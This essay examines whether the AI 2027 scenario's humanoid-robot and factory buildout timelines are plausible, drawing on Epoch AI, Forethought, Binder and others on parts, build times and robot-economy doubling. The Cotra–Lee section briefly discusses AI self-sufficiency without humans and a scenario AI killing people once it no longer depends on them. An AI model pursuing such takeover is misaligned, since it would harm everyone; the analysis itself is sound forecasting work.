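| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 3x |

Epoch warns that public data on the parts other than reducers is scarce and that its estimates for them are probably too low. Even so, a manufacturer that solved the reducer shortage would soon face shortages of other parts. Making a million humanoids a month would require suppliers to at least triple production of all ten parts at the same time, because a robot needs every one of them to work.

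Many robot parts are already plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors and tens of billions of bearings a year. It also makes about two billion kWh of batteries a year. If each robot carried a 2 kWh battery, 12 million robots would use just over 1% of that battery output.

Epoch's count doesn't cover where the parts come from, which would matter in an arms race. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out that the motor in every joint needs a rare earth magnet, and that China refines roughly 90% of rare earths. AI 2027's zones can buy from the ordinary economy, but many of an American factory's suppliers there are Chinese. China could slow the American buildout by withholding magnets, even if the world had enough for everyone.

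The actuators that contain these magnets and gears also account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, the suppliers of many critical parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production. A buyer with trillions of dollars could pay them to expand, so for AI 2027 the cost matters less than the time needed to build and equip their factories.

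### How many humanoids by 2030

Epoch AI also estimated how far humanoid production could grow by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly could do most manual work at the end of 2027, which is close to when AI 2027's buildout begins. Epoch considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million a year would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

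These rates are annualised, meaning output over a short period is expressed as a yearly figure, so they can be compared directly with AI 2027's twelve million. That figure is just above the range Epoch finds plausible for people to reach three years after the surge in demand. The zones reach it in about one year in the race ending, and OpenBrain is projected to reach it in about six months in the slowdown ending.

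Epoch gets a higher estimate when it uses growth rates from past surges in demand. It assumes that humanoid production will slow to a doubling every nine months and reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Doubling every nine months multiplies output by about 2.5 a year. The wars and other shocks in Epoch's comparison made yearly growth 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, which would raise that multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at those rates would turn 200,000 into roughly 9 to 34 million, and Epoch gives a range of 10 to 30 million. Its estimate from parts and factories is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, and parts shortages would ease only after the first year or so, which is all the time available in AI 2027.

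The table compares the dates at which humanoid production would reach 12 million a year. I have calculated the first three from Epoch's figures.

| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| Output keeps doubling every six months from 2025 | Early 2030 |
| 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, then growth as in past demand shocks | Mid-2030 to early 2031 |
| 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, then a doubling every nine months | Mid-2032 |
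| AI 2027, race ending | December 2028 |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Mid-2028 |

The first and third dates are easy to check. Going from 16,000 to 12 million takes just over nine and a half doublings. At six months per doubling, that is about 57 months from the middle of 2025. Going from 200,000 to 12 million takes almost six doublings, or 53 months at nine months per doubling. To reach 12 million by December 2028 instead, production would have to double every two months throughout 2028.

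Forecasters who assume no breakthrough expect much slower growth. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. By October, the firm had raised its forecast to over 750,000, Gasgoo reported. Shipments would have to double roughly once a year to reach the higher figure from about 54,000 in 2026.

These forecasts have tended to be too low. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted 14,000 humanoid sales in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later 50,000, according to an item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). But the forecasts would have to be too low by a factor of 16 for the world to make 12 million humanoids in 2030 without a surge in demand.

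If superintelligence came later than in AI 2027, humanoid production would need to grow less afterward to reach a million a month. If production doubled every nine months after 2027, it would pass 1.2 million a year by the end of 2029. It would then need to grow about ninefold, rather than the 60-fold required at the end of 2027. The scenario's authors have pushed back their date for superintelligence, which makes their claim about how quickly the buildout follows easier to believe.

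Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion. It also leaves out most of the effect of robots building robots, which it expects to matter after the first few waves of production. AI 2027 relies on superintelligent managers from the start and on robot labour soon afterwards, so it could be right even if all of Epoch's estimates are accurate. Epoch's work is not a hostile review, since Kokotajlo gave feedback on it and Dean's ideas inspired part of its component analysis. Its estimates are most useful as a measure of how much superintelligence would have to add. If people could get close to 12 million humanoids a year in three years, the work would have to go about three times as fast in the race ending and about six times as fast in the slowdown ending.

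### Hands or software

Nobody will order millions of humanoid robots until they can do most manual work. The speaker in Asterisk who expects a slow rollout doesn't think they are anywhere close to that. Evidence from 2026 points to problems with both their software and their hands.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do on fourteen tasks and concluded that the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and jobs without extensive retraining. Robots already pick warehouse goods of varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability, because companies can arrange the warehouse around them. Assembly is much harder. In the best demonstration of building flat-pack furniture, the robot could handle only one kind of plank, and a person did all the screwing. No one had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a computer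 case, although some robots could plug cables into sockets that were easy to reach.

If a robot can do a job when a person steers it but not on its own, its body is good enough for that job but its software isn't. Rivière and Denain describe cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that worked in offices and on campuses for over six months but needed human operators for many unusual situations. In another case, 1X's humanoid watered plants in a demonstration that didn't appear to be autonomous.

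However, a human operator can't stop a robot's fingers from wearing out. 易 reports that Tesla has settled most of Optimus's mechanical and electrical design, but that the hand remains the hardest part because of its custom gears, structure and durability requirements. The Information found that the hands and automated production-line equipment were making it difficult for Tesla to build robots reliably. XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles, according to Lambert.

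Hardware shortages can also slow software development. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for its Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and produce training data. At 400 robots a week, making 20,000 would take almost a year. In October, the company planned to demonstrate within a month or two that Optimus could perform tasks nobody had programmed.

Some factory jobs need neither humanlike hands nor much transfer of skills between tasks. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. AgiBot's G2 robot handles several kinds of test on a tablet inspection line. Epoch AI notes that better software has often made up for simple hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence did high-precision work with basic grippers. A robot factory might be able to divide its work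 into enough narrow, repetitive jobs to run on machines like these. Robots would have a harder time building the factory, because a construction site changes every day.

For now, software seems to be the main limit on how many jobs robots can do, while hands and parts limit how many capable robots companies can make. In AI 2027, superintelligence would probably solve the software problem first, since it could do much of that work inside a data centre. It could also design a better hand, but someone would still have to test how long it lasts. At 20 hours a day, a 5,000-hour test takes more than eight months, unless engineers can wear the hand out faster by working it harder than a factory would.

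## What superintelligent management could speed up

AI 2027 justifies its build times mainly by describing how AI would manage the work. In the scenario, almost a million superintelligences direct the conversion of the car plants. Each worker has a copy on a phone video call, telling them "exactly what piece to install where". Other copies are on calls with every supplier, tracking each part until it arrives. The AI also designs the robots and, in the race ending, the factories. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that conversion would be about five times as fast as in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain.

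Kokotajlo explained more of his reasoning in January 2025, three months before publication, in a discussion of Todd's estimate. He began with a world that had no superintelligence but wanted robots as badly as the Allies had wanted aircraft. From a quick look at wartime figures, he guessed that output would rise about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. He then added superintelligence, which he said could learn from two decades of data from Tesla, Ford, SpaceX and others. It might need only a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and the refit might take six months. Kokotajlo also noted that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that faces the same physical bottlenecks. He expected superintelligence to outdo Musk by at least as much as Musk outdoes competitors.

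He therefore treated five times wartime speed as a lower bound. He based the upper bound on the laws of physics and self-copying molecular machines. He guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, but thought that ten times a year for five years would be hard for people to achieve.

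Kokotajlo's guess is his five-year wartime path divided by five, so it depends on that path's tenfold yearly growth. At the rates Epoch AI found for American tanks and fighters, people would need about 8 to 11 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. At five times that speed, it would take 18 to 27 months. AI 2027 has twelve million robots a year, about an eightieth of a billion, so it is much more cautious than its lead author was in January.

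### Five times faster than what?

The fivefold speedup fits the slowdown ending's jump from 100,000 to a million robots a month fairly well. American tank and fighter production took 18 to 27 months to grow tenfold. A fifth of that is 3.6 to 5.4 months, and the jump takes four or five in the scenario. But OpenBrain also has to refit the first plants. If a refit takes people 6 to 10 months, it would take AI-led crews five to nine weeks. The refit and the tenfold rise would then be finished between late June and mid-September 2028, so OpenBrain would reach a million robots a month by mid-year only if both took the shortest time in these ranges.

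Alexander used a lower multiple in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said superintelligence might work three times faster than the wartime switch to bombers, the fastest conversion the team could find, and finish in about a year instead of three. The race ending roughly matches this, because its zones are making a million robots a month about a year after Agent-5 appears. The slowdown ending allows about five months, seven times faster than the bomber programme.

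Alexander sees room for improvement because the bomber effort was "kind of a comedy of errors". Chrysler's tank plant leaves less room for improvement. It took eight months to go from order to first tank, and a fivefold speed-up would cut that to seven weeks. The same speed-up would cut Tesla's recent refit at Fremont to under a month, but workers there spent 46 days just removing the old car lines.

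### The part that stays slow

Some of a factory's lead time goes on thinking, such as designing the product, laying out the line and working out why a machine keeps jamming. Some goes on coordination, as when a manager waits for a quote or reschedules a crew because a delivery is late. Physical processes like curing concrete, machining moulds, shipping equipment and running tests also take time. The builder also needs permission from planners, environmental regulators and the company that runs the grid.

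Superintelligence would help most with thinking. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, 400,000 copies of OpenBrain's model are thinking 75 times as fast as people in February 2028. At that speed, six months of engineering work would take about two and a half days.

The time spent on coordination might shrink almost as much. Alexander told Patel that Musk speeds up SpaceX by pressing workers about individual parts, and that he is limited by the hours in his day. If a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, a separate copy of the AI could follow up on each one full-time. Patel doubted that the AIs would know how to run such a large organisation and suggested they might need five years to learn, rather than the six to eight months the scenario allows. Kokotajlo replied that five years at 50 times human speed would give them 250 years of experience.

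Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a new plant takes six months of thinking, eight of coordination, seven of physical work and three of waiting for permission. None of these steps overlap, so the total is 24 months. If AI does the thinking and coordination 75 times faster, p is 14/24, or 0.58, and S is 1/(0.42 + 0.58/75), or about 2.4. The table adds two more changes.

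| Months spent on | People alone | AI thinks and coordinates 75x faster | Government also waives permits | Physical work also goes 1.5x faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coordination | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Physical work | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Permission | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Speed-up | 1x | 2.4x | 3.3x | 4.9x |

The AI's exact speed hardly matters after the first step. An infinitely fast AI would save only another six days.

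A project can go five times faster only if no more than a fifth of its original time is irreducible. In a 24-month project, that is 4.8 months. If exactly 4.8 months can't be shortened, everything else has to take no time. If 3.6 months can't be shortened, the rest must go 17 times faster, and if 2.4 months can't, nine times faster. Alexander's threefold speed-up is much easier, since it allows up to eight irreducible months.

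On these invented but reasonable figures, AI 2027's claim is demanding but not absurd. Working around the clock instead of one shift a day could speed up much of the physical work by half. The 75-fold gain in coordination is harder to believe, because suppliers, drivers and electricians would still respond at human speed. If coordination were only four times faster, the plant would take nearly seven months even with the other changes, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

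The limit implied by Amdahl's law can also be less firm than it looks. Builders often work on several tasks at once, and although shortening a task that runs alongside a longer one saves no time, overlapping two tasks saves time without speeding up either. A manager can also avoid a slow step, for example by ordering a steel frame instead of waiting for concrete. SynMax, a satellite-monitoring company, reviewed 138 data-centre projects due in 2025 and attributed differences in speed mainly to the construction method. Meta had the fastest single project, yet its 11 projects took longer on average than those of the industry as a whole. If the same company can build so quickly with one method and so slowly with others, an AI good at choosing methods could save a lot of time.

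### Musk's data centre

AI 2027's real-world example of fast construction is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that Musk built Colossus in about 10% of the usual time. In their scenario, superintelligences are as much better than Musk at managing construction as Musk is than an ordinary construction manager, and they also think faster.

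Huang's comparison was even more flattering to xAI. According to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years*, the article to which AI 2027 links, he contrasted the 19 days xAI took from setting up the hardware to the first training run with a normal three years of planning and one year of getting everything to work. Those 19 days were only part of the project, which HotHardware says took 122 days in total. Musk gave the 122-day figure when he announced that the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips was online (Fortune, 2024).

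xAI didn't have to put up a building. It moved into a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, and it ran the site on a schedule that was often ahead of the grid, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Portable gas generators supplied much of the early power, in an area that already had poor air quality. xAI then doubled the cluster in another 92 days or so.

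How impressive the 122 days look depends heavily on what counts as normal.

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Colossus, 122 days, against Huang's four years | 12x |
| Colossus, 122 days, against a typical two years | 6x |
| Colossus 2, six months to reach 200 megawatts, against about 15 months elsewhere | 2.5x |
| Colossus, 122 days, against 150 days from finished roof to operation | 1.2x |

The two-year figure is from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The 150 days are Epoch AI's assumed lag between completing a data centre's roof and switching the site on, which allows for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. That comparison is too harsh on xAI, because a builder starting from bare land can prepare power and cooling while the walls go up, and xAI's former appliance factory had little of either. The figures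 for Colossus 2, xAI's next site in Memphis, probably give the fairest comparison, since its rivals were also rich and in a hurry. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* takes those figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they take Huang's statement "with a massive grain of salt" and would otherwise project much faster growth. They are right to be wary, especially as Huang was praising a large customer. But even if the number is discounted, the comparison between Musk and superintelligence has a problem, because a second sixfold improvement would be much harder than the first. If Musk cut a 24-month job to four months, he presumably did it by removing idle time and indecision, and most of the remaining four months was physical work. Another sixfold improvement would finish the job in 20 days, about as long as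 xAI took to get from the first hardware to a training run.

Even the 2.5-fold speed advantage of Colossus 2 would bring the buildout in AI 2027 close to the scenario's dates. The most favourable estimate for a factory conversion without superintelligence, based on Musk's expectations for Fremont, is 17 to 20 months. At 2.5 times the speed, the conversion would take seven or eight months, and OpenBrain would reach a million robots a month by about September 2028 in the slowdown ending. The zones in the race ending could meet their December deadline if work started by the end of April. Both results assume that the plants can get enough parts.

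Fremont also shows why Colossus is a weak guide to robot factories. Musk runs both xAI and Tesla, but Colossus took xAI four months, and he expects Tesla's Fremont project to take at least 17. xAI was installing finished computers that Nvidia and its partners already made in large numbers, while Tesla's product and many of its parts are new.

### What money has bought the data-centre builders

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described the physical production of robots as "more of a bottleneck" than learning to operate them. He used AI data centres as a baseline for what ordinary people can do in peacetime, and said that the computing power companies use for training was growing about threefold a year. At that rate it would grow tenfold in 25 months, about as fast as wartime fighter production. But part of this growth comes from better chips, so the number of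 buildings doesn't have to grow as quickly.

Data-centre builders have had almost as much money as the factories in AI 2027. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. This money has sped up construction. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build sites that draw a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, in two years or less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, also reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But build times for the sites Epoch tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

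Money helps most when a company can buy a substitute for whatever is delayed. Latitude Media describes developers who face a long wait for the grid building gas plants on site and planning to connect later. Money helps much less when everyone needs the same slow product. Transformers that raise a generator's voltage for the grid take more than three years to arrive on average, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. According to Epoch AI, advanced chip-making machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI thinks political will, automation and robots could shorten such lead times, but not by enough to prevent a slowdown in the growth of computing power.

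Many projects miss their own schedules. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* cites figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that 26% of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were delayed. Sightline warned that as many as half of those due in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that in February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Goldman Sachs found that historically only about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within the next four quarters had opened on time.

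Some of the largest backlog figures overstate how much developers plan to build. Business Report counts roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects that still need a power supply, and 183 gigawatts with signed agreements. Developers often apply in several regions at once, as Goldman Sachs points out, so they never meant to build everything on the list. Projects that do break ground usually finish, because by then the developer has secured the workers, equipment and finance.

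Local opposition has become harder to buy off. Business Report notes a Gallup poll finding that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in 2026 while regulators write new rules. After the November midterms, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

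These problems would affect AI 2027's factories unevenly. Electricity is the biggest obstacle for data centres, but a car plant already has a grid connection and uses far less power than Colossus, which *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts at about 300 megawatts. Converting car plants would avoid much of the delay in getting power, but not the wait for specialised machinery, which is closer to the problem with transformers.

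The phone coaching in AI 2027 would be most useful against the shortage of skilled workers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that labour shortages threaten even the biggest technology companies' projects, and 63% of data-centre respondents in a survey by the consultancy Deloitte called these shortages their top challenge. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the coached workers could start with no knowledge of construction, and he called such a worker a "moist robot". Such coaching could work well for bolting a machine to the floor, but it would work less well for welding a pressure pipe, which takes hands-on practice that an instructor can't supply over the phone.

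### Cotra and Lee on doing without people

Welders' skill is an example of tacit knowledge, or know-how that people haven't written down. Tacit knowledge is central to a debate in Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who expects humanoids to take 10 to 20 years to spread. They argued about when AI will become self-sufficient, which Cotra defines as being able to maintain and expand its own factories, mines, power plants and computers if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10% chance of it happening in the next 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

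Lee relies mainly on the history of robots that worked before they were common. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship, a delivery company, used small wheeled robots to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee blames some mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits, and doubts that the hardware needed any breakthrough. He draws a similar lesson from Waymo. Ten years ago its cars handled about 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

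Cotra thinks that robots, like self-driving cars, have been held back more by software than by hardware. If so, superintelligence could remove the long software delay that Waymo faced, though it would still have to build the cars. Starship's slow expansion is harder to attribute to software, because Lee thinks its delivery robots already worked. But a delivery firm with thin margins had much less reason to hurry than a government in an arms race.

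Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Production depends on the tacit knowledge of thousands of specialists, who know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those specialists do, and that a generally capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error. Lee questions the financial reason, since automating the workers might not make a chip factory run much faster. Cotra expects the profit to come from opening more factories, because existing ones are already struggling to meet demand for AI chips.

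Patel raised a similar problem using the analogy of a Roman emperor who wants an industrial revolution but doesn't know how to start one. Kokotajlo liked the analogy but replaced the emperor with a group of modern people sent back to Rome, who know the broad plan but lack the practical skill. He thought they might achieve in 200 years, or perhaps 20, what historically took about 2,000. He expected superintelligence to learn by doing too, but much faster than people would. He asked Patel when a robot economy could manage without humans if superintelligence arrived in early 2028, and Patel guessed 2040. Kokotajlo summed up the gap as ten years instead of one.

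In AI 2027, car plants have an advantage over Lee's abandoned chip factories because their experienced workers are still there and the AI can ask them. Tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle for new robot parts, such as a durable hand, which nobody yet knows how to make in large numbers.

Lee also accepts most of what the AI 2027 scenario requires of AI management. He thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people were willing to live that way, which he hopes they wouldn't be. He disagrees with Cotra about how many people the AI would still need. She suggests that thousands might eventually be enough alongside millions of robots, while he thinks it would take far more, because someone has to be on site, at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space, when a robot fails. On Lee's view, the AI could direct a rapid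 buildout in 2028 and still depend on humans for decades, so it couldn't safely kill them in 2030.

Lee and Cotra both want to watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee says a rapid rise would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots aren't very good, and he also wants to see machines that are cheaper and easier to repair. The growth in 2026 shipments counts somewhat against him, though few of those robots do industrial work. Cotra also wants someone to map which steps in producing chips, power and robots still need people. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people.

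### What a special economic zone can waive

The zones in AI 2027 ease permitting, which could save years on some projects. Environmental impact statements, the detailed federal reviews that American law requires for some large projects, took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. Deloitte reports that they still take more than two years. Waiving them for a mine or a power station might remove the longest single delay.

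Waivers would help a converted car plant less than a new site, since a refit needs fewer approvals. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that the AI might at first have to use existing factories in ordinary cities, staffed by human workers, though he suggests small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. Desert zones that robots could fill with factories would come later. Waivers would therefore help less with reaching the first million robots a month than with the growth that follows.

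American companies can already build where rules are lighter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that they plan gigawatt sites in states such as Texas partly because there is less red tape and plenty of natural gas. The largest sites still take more than a year, so much of the delay must come from something other than local rules. A contractor quoted by Utility Dive described sites with excellent land and fibre connections that stall because the utility can't promise a date for power.

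Most of the suppliers would be outside the zones, and many would be abroad. An American waiver would not apply to a German equipment maker or a Chinese magnet supplier. Even in the United States, a transformer factory outside the zone would need its own permits, workers and machine tools before it could expand.

A government could extend the waivers to suppliers, or order them to serve the zones first. The president in AI 2027 already uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to transfer computing power to OpenBrain. Such priority works well while the zones are small, because they can take what they need from everyone else. But it doesn't increase the total supply of parts, and even the world's entire current supply of reducers would be enough for only a small part of a million humanoids a month.

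## How fast a robot economy could double

At first, the special economic zones in AI 2027 grow by taking machines and parts from the ordinary economy. Later they have to grow mainly by making their own. If a robot economy starts with N₀ robots and doubles every T years, then after t years it has

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

robots. Ten million robots that double every year become 20 million after one year, 80 million after three and about 10 billion after ten. If they double every two years instead, there are only 320 million after ten.

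A robot that can do factory work can help make more robots, so a robot factory can add to its own workforce. A washing-machine factory makes, say, a million machines a year and another million the year after, because its products don't help it make more. Until now, even extra factory machines have been of limited use without extra people to run them.

The doubling time T has to cover everything the robots depend on, including mines, steel mills, power stations and chip factories. If robots double every year but the electricity supply doubles every four years, many robots will soon have no power.

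### A factory's weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues choose their doubling time of about a year for zones without outside trade from a range of reference points, rather than deriving it. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and fast-developing countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten. Some plants and insects double in weeks. The fastest reference point is a hypothetical engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

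The reference point closest to AI 2027's figure is a car factory, which it says makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Its example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor. Lacking a weight for the plant, AI 2027 estimates one from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, since a skyscraper needs stronger supports. The plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would make its own weight in cars in less than five months. Even if it weighed a million tons, it would take only eight months.

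But the plant mostly assembles parts made in other factories. The steel, glass, battery materials and chips in each car come from mines, mills and chemical works with their own buildings and machines. If those buildings and machines together weighed four times as much as the Tesla plant, the whole chain would weigh about three million tons and would take two years to make its own weight in cars.

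The comparison is also limited because the plant makes cars, whereas a robot economy has to make factories. A ton of concrete floor is much easier to produce than a ton of car, but a ton of precision machine tools is harder, and comparing weights doesn't show which difference matters more. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the calculation "napkin math" and conclude only that a robotic economy could "perhaps" reproduce itself within a year. The calculation makes a doubling time of centuries look implausible, but it is too rough to distinguish one year from three.

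### Forethought's two estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates, in monetary terms, how fast robots could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control them. It is a rough research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The first estimate divides the value of a factory's capital by the value it adds each year. Value added excludes the cost of parts the factory buys, which removes part of the problem with the car plant. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, because many single companies are larger than that.) Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years.

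Forethought then adjusts this two-year figure, which is too short because it ignores the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total. But robot factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to more than make up for the missing labour cost. Superhuman AI management might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, so the final estimate is about a year or less. However, the starting figure counts every manufacturer, including makers of food and medicines, whose products can't be used to build new factories. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on.

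The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot would do three times as much work by running around the clock, and double that by matching the most productive people, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months.

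Forethought gives two reasons why this is too fast:

- The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. If the robots doubled every year, they would have to pay for a whole new factory within that year, so factory costs per robot would be ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time they would be five times as high.
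- Building quickly costs more. New factories usually take a year or two, and a five-month doubling would require them in weeks.

Neither problem matters much once the doubling time reaches about two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost. It doesn't correct for the falling value of each robot's work as more are built. The first robots might each do $240,000 worth of work, but the hundred-millionth would do less because it would be competing with all the others.

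Forethought summarises both results as roughly a year, but concludes in its appendix that real doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years". AI 2027's figure matches the summary but is shorter than this more cautious estimate. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### What comes before and after the first doublings

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, as it does on the building sites in AI 2027. Robots then take over the physical work and start building more robots. Eventually, nanotechnology makes it possible to build with machines far smaller than any robot.

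Forethought expects output to rise about tenfold in the first stage. It estimates that AI coaching could double what each worker produces, and that better organisation could triple what firms produce, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these three effects gives a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds to ten.

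This tenfold gain would happen only once, but it equals 3.3 doublings. If it happened within a year, it would contribute far more to the buildout of 2028 than the first robots could. The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Good management is one reason some workers produce more, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the improvement twice. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output without twice the materials and either more machines or more shifts.

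In the second stage, robots should become cheaper as factories gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, with an average of three for the whole economy. If the first doubling takes one year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Physical limits would prevent this, and Forethought guesses that the fastest possible doubling would take days or weeks. It compares this with rat populations, which can double in about six weeks.

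Learning can't make AI 2027's dates much more plausible, though, because at the pace Kokotajlo and colleagues give, the robot economy would double only once or twice between the end of 2028 and early 2030.

### Counting every supplier

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, answers the objection about bought-in parts better in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to model 398 industries. He added the robots and computers needed to replace their workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which they could all grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

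Binder assumes today's production methods, costlier mining and construction delays, and finds a growth rate of 0.59 a year when plants run at emergency capacity. Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by that rate gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. At full capacity, with every plant running every hour of the week, the doubling time would be nine months. People would surely consume part of the output, which would lengthen the doubling time to 2.2 years at emergency capacity and 1.2 years at full capacity.

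This supports AI 2027 much more strongly than the car factory does, because it covers the whole chain from ore to machine tool and doesn't rely on superintelligent inventors. Robots are such a small part of the total that even if they and the computers were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would still be just over two years at today's rates of use. But it isn't fully independent of Forethought's work, since Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method.

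Parts of the chain may be harder to expand than the tables suggest. A commenter on Part 1 thought advanced chip factories could become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling. Binder doubted this but acknowledged that one of his larger sectors could hide such a bottleneck. He is less worried about minerals, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short by the time the economy had quadrupled, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth without stopping it.

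In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets the robot economy choose different methods. It stops building offices, makes machines that are cheaper and wear out sooner, and brings back older ways of working that used more labour and less equipment. He estimates that the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months. These changes are less certain, and construction delays become a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. If new capital would grow at a rate a without any delay, and takes τ years to build, the actual growth rate g satisfies

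g = a · e^(−gτ)

A six-month delay lengthens a one-year doubling time by 30%, to nearly 16 months, and a four-month doubling time by almost 80%, to just over seven months.

All of these rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The American economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but not much of the machinery that makes other machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift to heavy industry, starting on the day robots and AI can do all human work. Binder finds that energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, couldn't double in the first two years even if the country reinvested everything above current consumption. With realistic delays, the first doubling would take about four years and the second about two more.

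More money would help less than one might expect. Binder also has a simpler model, in which investors put a fixed share s of national output Y into a separate robot economy that grows at rate g. Its capital after t years is

K(t) = (sY/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)

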